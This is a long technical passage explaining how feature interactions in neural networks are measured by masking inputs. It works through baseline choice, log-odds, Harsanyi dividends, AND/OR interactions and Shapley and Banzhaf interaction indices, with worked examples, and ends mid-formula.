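# Measuring high-order feature interactions in deep networks by masking inputs against a baseline value

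## How masking turns a network's output into a measurable game

A deep neural network can be treated as a function from many inputs to one output of interest, such as the score for "cat" given an image or for a particular next word given a text. Inputs interact when their joint effect on that output differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a network that scores film reviews has to respond to "not good" differently from the sum of its separate responses to "not" and "good".

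One common way to measure such interactions is to leave the network's weights unchanged, hide different sets of inputs, and compare the resulting outputs. The arithmetic comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups of players produce and share a payoff. Here, the inputs are the players and the network's output is the payoff.

### Variables, baseline values and masked inputs

An input variable is one unit that the experimenter can keep or hide, such as a word, an image patch or a table column. The experimenter chooses what counts as a unit. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited language models that return probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The audit treats whole words as variables because tokenizers (the programs that cut text into pieces for a model) often break up a blood-pressure reading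 such as 68/40. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, also chose words, because models can split the same word differently. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B keeps it as one. They vary only the words of a question and its answer options. The prompt template stays fixed, so the measured values include any interactions between the template and the question.

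Hiding a variable is less simple than it sounds. A player can stay at home, but a typical network needs a value in every slot. The experimenter therefore puts in a stand-in, the baseline value. In the notation of Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, N is the set of all n variables, S is the subset to keep, and the masked input x_S has the entries

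(x_S)_i = x_i if i is in S, and b_i if it is not,

where b_i is the baseline value of variable i. The value function v(S) is the network's output on x_S. So v(N) is the output on the original input, and v(∅) is the output when every variable has its baseline value.

Each variable is either masked or left unchanged, so n variables give 2^n masked inputs. Ten variables give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. In Delaunay's tests, an explanation built from 512 masked versions of one input took between 13 and 54 seconds on the faster models. At that rate, the full set for twenty words would take roughly 7 to 31 hours. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, therefore selected 10 patches per image, 10 words or phrases per prompt, and 9 regions per three-dimensional point cloud. Claims about the interactions "in an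 image" often cover only ten patches of it.

Masking can also produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the network was trained on, and the network's response to it may have little to do with the variables still visible. Ren and colleagues give the example of three blacked-out image regions that together form a black line, which then influences the output as a new pattern. Delaunay notes that in text, a [MASK] placeholder is a symbol that models trained to predict the next word never saw in pre-training. Oh (2026) points out in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that replacing a column in a table without regard to the columns correlated with it can create unrealistic rows and force the model to extrapolate. For example, a row might combine an age of six with a mortgage.

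Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Enouen and Liu (2026), in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions*, find the "garbage in, garbage out" objection convincing whenever features are correlated. But Ren and colleagues argue that networks differ in their inference logic, so a baseline value that looks odd to a person need not create an odd feature for a given network. That seems right, but it means we can't judge a baseline value by looking at the masked image and have to test the network instead.

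### One number per masked input

A classifier returns a list of probabilities, but v(S) has to be a single number. Ren and colleagues convert the probability p that the network assigns to the true class into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Qin and colleagues do the same with the probability of the correct next token. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, 2.2 to about 0.9, and 4.6 to about 0.99.

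Zhang and colleagues also allow the logit, the raw score for a class before softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. Unlike the logit, the log-odds of a class depend on the other classes' scores, because they equal the class's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of every other class's logit.

The usual argument for log-odds is that they can take any real value, whereas probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. This makes log-odds a more natural target for a model that adds contributions together, according to *ContextCite* (2024), a method for tracing a model's statements to passages in its context. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same transformation for the same reason. A second argument is that log-odds show changes in confident predictions more clearly. In Delaunay's example, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to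 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

### The second difference

Measuring the smallest interaction requires two variables and four outputs. The example below uses the phrase "not good" and invented numbers, where v is the log-odds that a review is positive.

| Words kept | v |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 |
| "not" | −0.4 |
| "good" | 2.2 |
| "not" and "good" | −1.8 |

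Starting from neither word, "not" alone changes the output by −0.6 and "good" alone by +2.0. If the two effects simply added up, the phrase would score 0.2 − 0.6 + 2.0 = 1.6. It scores −1.8. The gap of −3.4 is the second difference:

v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅) = −1.8 + 0.4 − 2.2 + 0.2 = −3.4.

Here v(ij) is the value with both i and j kept. The −3.4 is also the change in the effect of "good", from 2.0 when "not" is masked to −1.4 when "not" is present. The formula is symmetric, so starting from "not" gives the same answer. The second difference is exactly zero when the output is the sum of a term that depends only on i and a term that does not depend on i.

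A negative second difference does not always mean that two variables are redundant. Let both variables equal 1 in the input and 0 at baseline. A function that outputs 1 only when both are 1 (an AND) gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and a function that outputs 1 when at least one is 1 (an OR) gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Oh observes, however, that an AND with one inactive input can yield the same value as an OR with both inputs active. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and the baseline is (0, 1). The AND then outputs 0 with both variables kept, 1 with only the first kept, 0 with only the second kept and 0 with neither. Its second difference is −1, the same as the OR's, even though an AND needs both variables to be 1.

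### How the choice of scale creates an interaction

The second difference also depends on whether v is a probability or log-odds. Suppose two variables each add 2 to the log-odds.

| Variables kept | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.500 |
| i | 2 | 0.881 |
| j | 2 | 0.881 |
| i and j | 4 | 0.982 |
| second difference | 0 | −0.280 |

The same network has no interaction on the log-odds scale but a sizeable negative one on the probability scale. The reverse can also happen. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 have a second difference of zero, but the corresponding log-odds have a second difference of about +0.50.

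Statisticians know that whether two variables interact can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes a model that is additive in log-odds, in which one variable's effect is 15 percentage points at one setting of the other variable and 23 at the next. The blog calls this difference "purely mechanical". *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the interaction of two treatments as p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, the second difference in response rates. It also lists a version built from odds ratios, whose logarithm is the second difference in log-odds, and a trial can find an interaction by one definition and none by the other.

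*Beyond Additivity* (2025) favors transforming the output because bounded or skewed payoffs can induce spurious interactions that disappear after a suitable transformation. Delaunay's results are more mixed. In tests with planted rules, where the true logic was known, log-odds recovered OR interactions more reliably than probabilities did when probabilities were near their ceiling, but did worse on AND interactions. This weakness may partly arise because log-odds magnify trivial differences between probabilities near zero. For example, an increase in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the log-odds. Log-odds are therefore a defensible convention rather than the only correct scale, and an interaction score means little unless the reader knows which scale was used.

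### Order and context size

Real inputs have more than two variables, and the others have to be in some state while an experimenter tests a pair. If S is the set of other variables left unmasked, the second difference in that context is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

The order of an interaction is the number of variables in the interacting set, so any pair has order 2. The context size m is the number of other variables left unmasked during the test. For example, adding "only" to the earlier phrase gives "not only good". In this invented example, with "only" left unmasked, the network outputs 0.2 with neither of the other words, 0.3 with "not", 1.7 with "good" and 2.0 with both. The second difference for "not" and "good" is now 2.0 − 0.3 − 1.7 + 0.2 = 0.2, compared with −3.4 before. The order is still 2, but the context size has increased from 0 to 1.

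With ten variables, each pair has 2^8 = 256 possible contexts, 70 of them of size 4.

The literature often uses "order" both for the number of variables in a pattern and for the number left visible during a measurement. Ren and colleagues define the order of a pattern as the number of variables in it, but their "m-order Shapley value" measures the effect of a single variable with m others present. Zhang and colleagues likewise define order by set size, but their "average k-order output" is the average output over all masked inputs that keep exactly k variables. A "high-order" effect can therefore be either of two different findings, an effect of many variables acting together or an effect of one or two variables measured while many others are visible.

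### The Shapley value and where the tools came from

The best-known summary of such a game gives each variable one number and does not mention interactions at all. The Shapley value of variable i is

φ_i = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the variables in S. The first weights that change by the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when all n variables are added in random order. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule satisfying four axioms: a variable that never changes the output gets zero, interchangeable variables get equal shares, the shares sum to v(N) − v(∅), and each variable's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each game.

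For "not good", the formula averages two changes per word. "Not" gets (−0.6 − 4.0)/2 = −2.3 and "good" gets (2.0 − 1.4)/2 = 0.3, which sum to the total change of −2.0. Each score is the word's solo effect plus half of the −3.4 interaction. "Good" has a strong effect in each context, but the two effects nearly cancel, so its score of 0.3 makes it look almost irrelevant. Attribution scores routinely hide this kind of cancellation, which is the main reason to measure interactions separately.

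These scores also depend on the scale of the model's output. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that when a model is linear in log-odds, a feature's Shapley value for the log-odds does not depend on the values of the other features, but its Shapley value for the probability depends on all of them.

The idea of an interaction is older than the game theory. Enouen and Liu trace it to Ronald Fisher's analysis of crop experiments in the 1920s and to John Tukey, who identified non-additivity as its defining property in 1949. Because experiments were expensive, researchers commonly ignored interactions among three or more factors or assumed they were zero. In game theory, which had no such constraint, John Harsanyi's 1963 work introduced what is now called the Harsanyi dividend, the part of a payoff that belongs to one exact group of players and to no smaller group within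 it. In 1999, Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended Shapley's axioms from single players to sets, which produced the Shapley interaction index. Machine-learning researchers were applying the Shapley value to individual predictions by about 2010. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's 2017 paper on their method SHAP made it popular for feature attribution, the scoring of each input's contribution to an output. A trained network can be run on thousands of masked inputs at little expense, so researchers can now measure the high-order interactions that earlier experimenters set aside, at least for a dozen or so variables.

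### What researchers disagree about

Researchers disagree over which combination of differences to call "the interaction". For "not" and "good" in "not only good", it could be −3.4, 0.2 or some average of the two. The Harsanyi dividend assigns a separate value to each exact set of words, so it attributes the shift from −3.4 to 0.2 to the three words jointly. Shapley interaction indices average over contexts. Shapley's axioms determine a unique value for single variables, but *Beyond Additivity* notes that different extensions of them to sets of variables lead to different indices.

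The other disagreement is over what should replace an absent input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based work, and the replacement is a large part of that choice. For example, there are several ways to hide "not" in the sentence "The film was not good". Deleting the word leaves a sentence that praises the film. A [MASK] token leaves a gap that either "very" or "not" could fill. Substituting words from other reviews produces a set of sentences over which the network's output can be averaged. Each option can give a different output for the sentence without "not", and therefore a different second difference.

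## Interaction as the effect of one exact set of inputs: the Harsanyi dividend

The Harsanyi dividend gives one number to every exact set of inputs, whatever its size. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the main advocate of this definition, treats each large dividend as an elementary rule that the network applies to the input. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, count more than twenty papers in this line of work.

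### The definition and a three-word case

The dividend of a non-empty set S of input variables is

I(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where |S| is the number of variables in S. The output with all of S kept gets a plus sign, each output with one member masked gets a minus sign, each output with two members masked gets a plus sign, and so on. Everything outside S stays masked throughout. For a single variable the formula gives v(i) − v(∅), and for a pair it gives the second difference with all other variables masked. For three variables it gives

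I(ijk) = v(ijk) − v(ij) − v(ik) − v(jk) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k) − v(∅).

The invented outputs for "not only good" supply all eight values.

| Words kept | v | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | – |
| "not" | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| "only" | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "good" | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| "not", "only" | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| "not", "good" | −1.8 | −3.4 |
| "only", "good" | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| all three | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The last dividend is 2.0 − 0.3 + 1.8 − 1.7 − 0.4 + 0.2 + 2.2 − 0.2 = 3.6. A shorter calculation uses the fact that the dividend of a set S with a variable i added equals the dividend of S with i always present minus the dividend of S with i masked. A third-order dividend is therefore the change that a third variable makes to a second-order one. The dividend of "not" and "good" is 0.2 with "only" present and −3.4 with "only" masked, so the third-order dividend is 0.2 − (−3.4) = 3.6.

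Some papers first subtract v(∅) from every output. This does not change the dividend of a non-empty set, because the formula has as many plus signs as minus signs, so the constant cancels.

### Why the dividends add back up to the output

The dividends contain enough information to rebuild every masked output. Take the dividends of all non-empty sets inside S and add v(∅):

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ over all non-empty T ⊆ S of I(T).

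For "not good" this gives 0.2 − 0.6 + 2.0 − 3.4 = −1.8, and for the whole phrase it gives 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.0 + 2.0 + 0.7 − 3.4 − 0.5 + 3.6 = 2.0. Zhang's group calls this property universal matching.

The proof is a matter of counting. The formula gives I(∅) = v(∅), so the right-hand side is the sum of I(T) over all subsets T of S, including the empty one. Substituting the definition gives

Σ over T ⊆ S of Σ over L ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T| − |L|) v(L).

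Now fix one set L and collect everything that multiplies v(L). It appears once for each T that contains L and lies inside S. Let k = |S| − |L| be the number of variables in S but outside L. Each such T consists of L plus some m of these k variables. There are C(k, m) ways to choose them, where C(k, m) is the binomial coefficient, and each choice contributes a sign of (−1)^m. The total weight on v(L) is

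Σ from m = 0 to k of C(k, m)(−1)^m = (1 − 1)^k,

which is 0 when k is at least 1. When k = 0, L is S itself and the weight is 1. Every other output cancels, which leaves v(S).

Ren, Li and colleagues prove in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that no other set of numbers has this property. The argument starts with the empty set and moves to larger sets. The empty set must have the value v(∅). Each single variable must then have v(i) − v(∅), since nothing else can make up the difference. Each pair must have v of the pair minus the values assigned to its two members and the empty set. In the same way, v and the values already assigned to smaller sets determine the value of every larger set.

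### The case for reading a dividend as an AND rule

Let z_i equal 1 if variable i is kept and 0 if it is masked. The reconstruction formula then becomes

v = v(∅) + Σ over all non-empty T of I(T) · (the product of z_i over all i in T).

The product is 1 only if every member of T is present. Masking any member makes it 0 and removes the whole of I(T), as in an AND rule. Ren, Li and colleagues give the example "sit down and take it easy", in which "take", "it" and "easy" jointly mean "calm down". Masking any of the three words removes that contribution. They describe the rules as a causal graph, but this covers only how the network's input affects its output, not causes in the world that the data describe.

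The same reading applies to language models and other kinds of input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the words "laws", "of" and "motion" in a physics prompt jointly add 0.41 to a language model's score for "acceleration" as the next word. Ren, Gao and colleagues found that, in a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, a motorbike's light and front wheel together usually had a positive dividend, while its front wheel, back frame and middle frame together usually had a negative one.

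The best argument for this view is that the rules have to account for all 2^n masked outputs. An explanation that gives each variable a single score can't do that in general. The Shapley values for "not good" were −2.3 and 0.3, which add up to the correct output for the full phrase when combined with the baseline output of 0.2. But they predict 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 for "good" alone, and the actual output is 2.2.

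The dividend also recovers planted rules exactly. If a function adds an amount c when all the variables in T are present and adds nothing otherwise, then I(T) = c and every other dividend is zero. When a function is the sum of several such rules, its dividends are the sums of the rules' dividends, so rules planted on different sets don't affect each other's dividends. If a variable always adds the same amount, whatever else is present, the dividend is zero for every set that contains it and at least one other variable. The Shapley-style indices are weighted sums of dividends, which supports the group's claim that dividends are the more basic quantity.

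Exact reconstruction does not by itself show that the dividends are the network's own rules, because the proof uses no facts about neural networks. It would work equally well for a table of 2^n random numbers, since it converts 2^n outputs into 2^n dividends and back without loss. Calling the dividends the network's own rules mainly requires that a few of them are large and the rest are close to zero, which is an empirical question. Ren, Gao and colleagues accept this and describe proving sparsity as the "core task".

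The rules also may not correspond to steps the network computes. For "not only good", the decomposition contains a "not good" rule worth −3.4 and a three-word rule worth +3.6 that more than cancels it. The network might compute the negation and then cancel it, or it might recognize "not only" at an early layer and never compute the negation. The eight outputs would be the same in both cases, and therefore so would the dividends.

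### What the baseline does to the definition

A Taylor expansion gives a second way to derive the dividend and shows why the baseline value is part of the definition. It writes a smooth function as a sum of terms around a chosen point, where each term is a derivative at that point multiplied by powers of the distances from it. If the chosen point is the fully masked input b, a typical term contains a product such as (x_1 − b_1)²(x_3 − b_3).

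Masking variable 1 sets x_1 equal to b_1. The first distance becomes zero, and every term that contains it disappears. The output v(S) therefore consists of exactly those terms that involve no variable outside S. Sorting the terms by the exact set of variables they involve gives one total per set, and these totals add up to v(S) for every S. Only the dividends can do that, so the totals are the dividends. Ren, Gao and colleagues write the result as

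I(S) = Σ over κ in Q_S of [∂^(κ_1 + … + κ_n) v / ∂x_1^κ_1 … ∂x_n^κ_n at x = b] · [the product of (x_i − b_i)^κ_i over i in S] / (κ_1! … κ_n!).

Here κ_i is the exponent on the distance for variable i. Q_S contains every list of exponents that are at least 1 for the variables in S and 0 for all others. The order of an interaction is the number of variables in it, regardless of their exponents, so the term above has degree three but belongs to the pair {1, 3}.

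The formula requires the Taylor series to converge to the network's output. Many networks use ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero and leave positive values unchanged. Such networks are piecewise linear and have no useful higher derivatives, so Ren, Gao and colleagues replace the derivatives with finite differences. The original definition of I(S) uses only the network's outputs, so it applies to any network.

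The Harsanyi dividend depends heavily on the baseline value b. For example, suppose the function is x_1 · x_2 · x_3 and all three inputs equal 2, so the output is 8.

| Baseline value | v(∅) | Each single variable | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a baseline of 0, masking any variable makes the output 0, so the entire output of 8 is a third-order interaction. With a baseline of 1, the outputs are 1, 2, 4 and 8 as the number of variables kept goes from none to three. The output with all variables masked contributes 1, and so does each single variable, each pair and the triple. The total is 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8, of which the third-order interaction is only 1. Since the function and the input are the same in both cases, a statement that a network "uses a third-order interaction" is always relative to a baseline.

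Both rows of the table reconstruct their own masked outputs exactly, so the reconstruction property can't show which baseline is better. Ren, Li and colleagues write the dividends as a function of the baseline values and adjust those values to make the dividends sparser, which they can do without losing exact reconstruction.

### OR interactions

Dividends make some relationships look complicated. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative. Suppose the output is 0 with both adjectives masked and −2 with either or both present. The dividends are then −2 for "boring", −2 for "disappointing" and +2 for the pair. The +2 corrects for counting the same effect twice, and doesn't mean that the two words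 together express approval.

The general pattern follows from writing OR as "not all absent", which in terms of the z_i is

1 − (1 − z_1)(1 − z_2) … (1 − z_m).

Multiplying out the expression for an OR of m variables gives a term for every non-empty subset of them, with a coefficient of +1 for subsets of odd size and −1 for subsets of even size. An OR of three variables therefore has seven nonzero dividends, and one of ten variables has 1,023. Ren, Gao and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes the sky from any one of many blue patches. A person would call that one rule, but it produces nonzero dividends for a huge number of sets.

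Zhang's group therefore defined a second quantity, the OR interaction. For a non-empty set S it is

I_or(S) = −Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(N∖T),

where N∖T is the set of all variables except those in T. The dividend starts from a fully masked input and restores members of S. This formula starts from the complete input and masks them. For the film review, with the two adjectives as the only variables, the pair gets

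−[v(∅) − v("disappointing") − v("boring") + v(both)] = −[0 + 2 + 2 − 2] = −2,

and each adjective alone gets 0. One OR interaction replaces three dividends.

OR interactions satisfy their own reconstruction requirement, which is that the output v(T) equals v(∅) plus the OR interactions of all sets that share at least one variable with T. Li and Zhang report a proof that no other measure satisfies this requirement. A set's OR effect remains until all its variables are masked.

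An OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) derive this in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* from the logical identity between "A or B" and "not (not A and not B)". If the baseline value of each word counts as its presence and the original word as its absence, the dividend of the pair is +2, the joint effect of both adjectives being missing. The minus sign in the OR formula turns this back into −2. Because of this symmetry, expressing an AND in OR terms takes as many interactions as expressing an OR in AND terms. For example, an AND of two variables with effect 1 becomes OR interactions of +1 for each variable and −1 for the pair.

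### Separating AND from OR

A real network may contain both AND and OR relationships. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the intended result as a logical model with a list of AND rules and a list of OR rules. Each rule has a weight, and the model predicts an output by adding the weights of the rules that a masked input triggers.

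Such a model is no longer unique, because there are 2^n outputs to match and about twice as many interactions to match them with. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, illustrate this with a function that is the sum of three ANDs and one OR of two variables. Those four interactions describe it, but so do six ANDs, because x_4 OR x_5 equals x_4 + x_5 − x_4·x_5.

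The group looks for the possible description with the smallest total strength. Chen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the sentence "A stitch in time saves nine".

1. Run the network on every masked version of the input. Six words give 64 versions. A masked word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, gives way to the embedding of a special placeholder token.
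2. Split each output into two parts, v_and(T) = 0.5 v(T) + γ_T and v_or(T) = 0.5 v(T) − γ_T. The parts always sum to v(T), and γ_T is an adjustable number, one for each of the 64 versions.
3. Compute the AND interactions from v_and with the dividend formula, and the OR interactions from v_or with the OR formula.
4. Adjust the γ_T by gradient descent to reduce the sum of |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)| over all sets S. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new values until the sum stops falling.
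5. Keep the interactions whose absolute value exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues use 5% of the largest value, and Zhou and colleagues use 15%.

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) calls the interactions above the threshold salient and the others noisy patterns.

The sum in step 4 is an L1 penalty, which the statistical method Lasso also uses to push small coefficients to exactly zero. Two functions of two variables show how the penalty favors the simpler description. The first function outputs 1 if either variable is present, and the second outputs 1 only if both are. The entries give the summed absolute interactions for three possible splits.

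| Split | OR function | AND function |
|---|---|---|
| everything in v_and (γ_T = 0.5 v(T)) | 3 | 1 |
| half in each (γ_T = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| everything in v_or (γ_T = −0.5 v(T)) | 1 | 3 |

The penalty is smallest when the OR function is assigned entirely to the OR part and the AND function entirely to the AND part, which is the desired split.

Every split reproduces the network's outputs exactly, so the outputs alone can't determine which split is right. Chen and colleagues justify the penalty by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. This preference is reasonable, but it builds sparsity into the measurement. Different splits can also have the same penalty. An AND over one variable and an OR over one variable are the same rule, so assigning an effect of 1 to either, or half to each, gives the same penalty. In practice, different starting values of γ can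 lead to different sets of interactions.

Chen and colleagues respond by analyzing several networks trained for the same task together. For each set of variables, their main penalty counts only the largest interaction in any network. If one network has a strong interaction on some set, the others can have it too without increasing this penalty, so the procedure favors interactions that the networks share. They add a smaller penalty on all interactions, because otherwise the procedure could shift effects into values that the main penalty ignores.

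### The noise term

Small errors in the outputs accumulate in the dividend of S, because it adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs. Chen and colleagues show that if each output carries an independent error with variance σ², the dividend has an error variance of 2^|S| σ². For a set of ten variables, the typical error is 32 times that of a single output, so high-order dividends can be large because of these errors alone.

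The method therefore allows a small correction δ_T to each output and learns it along with γ_T. In the version by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, the two parts become 0.5(v(T) − δ_T) + γ_T and 0.5(v(T) − δ_T) − γ_T. Li and Zhang suggest limiting the correction to 5% of |v(N) − v(∅)|, the change in output between the fully masked and the complete input. Chen and colleagues use 2%, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues use 1%. The correction makes the reconstruction approximate, with an error no larger than the limit if all interactions are included.

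Even if each output can be corrected by at most 1% of the total change in output, the corrections can have a large effect on high-order interactions. A tenth-order dividend adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so it magnifies corrections as well as errors. If all 1,024 corrections reach the limit with the right signs, they can change the dividend by 1,024 × 1%, or about ten times the total change in output. An actual optimization may never come near this extreme, since the corrections also alter lower-order dividends.

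### Cost, and the restriction to about ten variables

For n variables, the full procedure requires 2^n masked inputs and produces 2^n AND values and 2^n OR values. Chen and colleagues once used all 15 tokens of a sentence, which required 32,768 masked inputs. They usually use 8 to 10 variables per input, and these runs took an average of about 45 seconds per sentence for a pair of BERT language models and 27 seconds per image for a pair of image classifiers. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report 30 to 50 seconds per input for larger language models.

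Researchers usually keep the computation manageable by selecting about ten patches or words, as described earlier. Zhou and colleagues likewise pick five white and five black stones from a Go position evaluated by the open-source program KataGo. Another option is to group inputs into larger units. For three-dimensional shapes made of 2,500 points, Ren, Gao and colleagues treat each labeled part, such as a wheel, as one variable. There are also faster algorithms. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues cite the Sparse Möbius Transform (the Möbius transform is another name for the conversion from outputs to dividends), which requires computation that grows roughly as nK log n when only K interactions matter. The speedup depends on interactions being sparse, which is often what researchers want to test.

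The selection of words can exclude important interactions. For sentiment analysis, Chen and colleagues skip stop words, common words that supposedly carry little meaning, before choosing ten tokens. Standard stop-word lists often include "not" and "only". Such a list would leave "good" as the single variable in "not only good".

The words that aren't selected usually stay in the input as a fixed background, and this changes what a dividend measures. Let B be the set of background variables. The dividend measured for a selected set S is then

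Σ over all B′ ⊆ B of I(S ∪ B′),

where each I on the right is a dividend of the complete input. This follows from a result of Ren, Li and colleagues on the joint effect of a set in a given context. With "only" as background, "not" and "good" get −3.4 + 3.6 = 0.2. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the inputs had at least 30 words, of which ten were variables. Each reported "pair" was therefore a sum of at least 2^20, or about a million, dividends of the complete input, with orders from 2 up to 22 or more.

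## Interaction as an average over contexts: the Shapley-style indices

The Harsanyi dividend of "not" and "good" uses the −3.4 measured with "only" masked but not the 0.2 measured with "only" present. Another approach is to average the pair's joint effect over many contexts. Many averages are possible, so researchers who take this approach first state axioms that the scores should satisfy and then look for an average that satisfies them. They have chosen different axioms, so their indices differ.

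### The discrete derivative

All of these indices start from the discrete derivative of a set S in a context T, where T contains no member of S:

Δ_S v(T) = Σ over all L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L).

The discrete derivative is the dividend formula with the variables in T left unmasked throughout. It equals the sum of the dividends I(S ∪ L) over all sets L ⊆ T, as does the effect measured with background words left in place. Any average of discrete derivatives is therefore a weighted sum of dividends. If the experimenter draws the context at random, the weight on each dividend I(S ∪ L) is the probability that the context contains all of L.

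A pure three-way AND shows how the indices differ. Suppose the output is w when all three variables are present and 0 otherwise. The only nonzero dividend is I(123) = w, so every pair has a dividend of 0. The discrete derivative of the pair {1, 2} is 0 when variable 3 is masked and w when it is present. An index that averages over contexts gives the pair some fraction of w, depending on how often its contexts include variable 3.

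### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

The Shapley interaction index of S is

SII(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ N∖S of [ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] · Δ_S v(T).

For a single variable this is the Shapley value. For larger sets, imagine fusing the members of S into one player and adding all the players in random order. The context is whatever comes before the fused player. The dividend of a larger set T counts only if all |T| − |S| of its other members come first, that is, if the fused player is last among |T| − |S| + 1 players. Each of them is equally likely to be last, so

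SII(S) = Σ over all T ⊇ S of I(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1).

When S is a single variable, the weight is 1/|T|, so the Shapley value divides each set's dividend equally among the variables in that set. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) write it this way in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*. In the three-way AND, each variable gets w/3 and each pair gets w/2.

The Banzhaf interaction index uses a simpler random context, in which a fair coin decides whether each other variable is present:

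BII(S) = (1/2^(n − |S|)) · Σ over all T ⊆ N∖S of Δ_S v(T) = Σ over all T ⊇ S of (1/2)^(|T| − |S|) I(T).

For the three-way AND, this index gives w/4 to each variable and w/2 to each pair. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) uses the index to explain models. The paper prints a pair score of w for the same example, but its own definition gives w/2.

Both indices satisfy three of Shapley's four axioms, extended from single variables to sets: linearity (for sums of functions), symmetry (for interchangeable variables) and the dummy axiom (for variables that never change the output). Many weightings satisfy all three, so Roubens and Grabisch (1999) added a recursive axiom in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*. For a pair {i, j}, it sets the score equal to the score of i with j always present minus the score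 of i with j absent. If variable 2 of the three-way AND is always present, variables 1 and 3 form a two-way AND and the Shapley value of variable 1 is w/2. If variable 2 is absent, the value is 0, so the score of the pair {1, 2} is w/2. The recursive axiom gives the Shapley interaction index when starting from the Shapley value, and the Banzhaf interaction index when starting from the Banzhaf value (the same coin-flip average for one variable).

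The Banzhaf index has another property that Patel and colleagues consider important for text. If the experimenter merges two variables into one unit, the unit's interaction with a third variable equals the sum of the two original interactions. So when a tokenizer splits "isn't" into "is" and "n't", their interactions with another word add up to that of "isn't". The Shapley interaction index lacks this property. In a four-way AND, it gives each pair w/3, so two pairs sum to 2w/3, but after a merger the pair containing the merged unit gets w/2. The Banzhaf index gives each pair w/4 before the merger and w/2 after it.

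### Whether the scores should sum to the output

Neither index divides up the output. Shapley values already sum to v(N) − v(∅), so adding interaction scores usually makes the total too high or too low. In the three-way AND, the single and pair scores of the Shapley interaction index sum to 3(w/3) + 3(w/2) = 2.5w, but the output changes by only w. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) calculates that in an AND of n variables, the pair scores alone sum to n/2 times the AND's strength, so the excess depends on n.

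Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, consider it vital that scores sum to the change in output, because otherwise the scale of the scores has no clear meaning. Patel and colleagues deliberately drop this requirement and treat the scores as rates of change, closer to gradients than to shares of a prediction. This is reasonable for ranking pairs, but it rules out statements such as "this pair accounts for 40% of the score".

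One remedy keeps the pair scores and adjusts the single ones. Subtracting half of a variable's pair scores from its Shapley value gives w/3 − (w/2 + w/2)/2 = −w/6 in the three-way AND, and the total becomes 3(w/2) − 3(w/6) = w. Oh attributes the general version, n-Shapley values, to Bordt and von Luxburg (2023). With top order k, the largest set size that gets a score, it is

Σ over all T ⊇ S with |T| ≤ k of B_(|T| − |S|) · SII(T),

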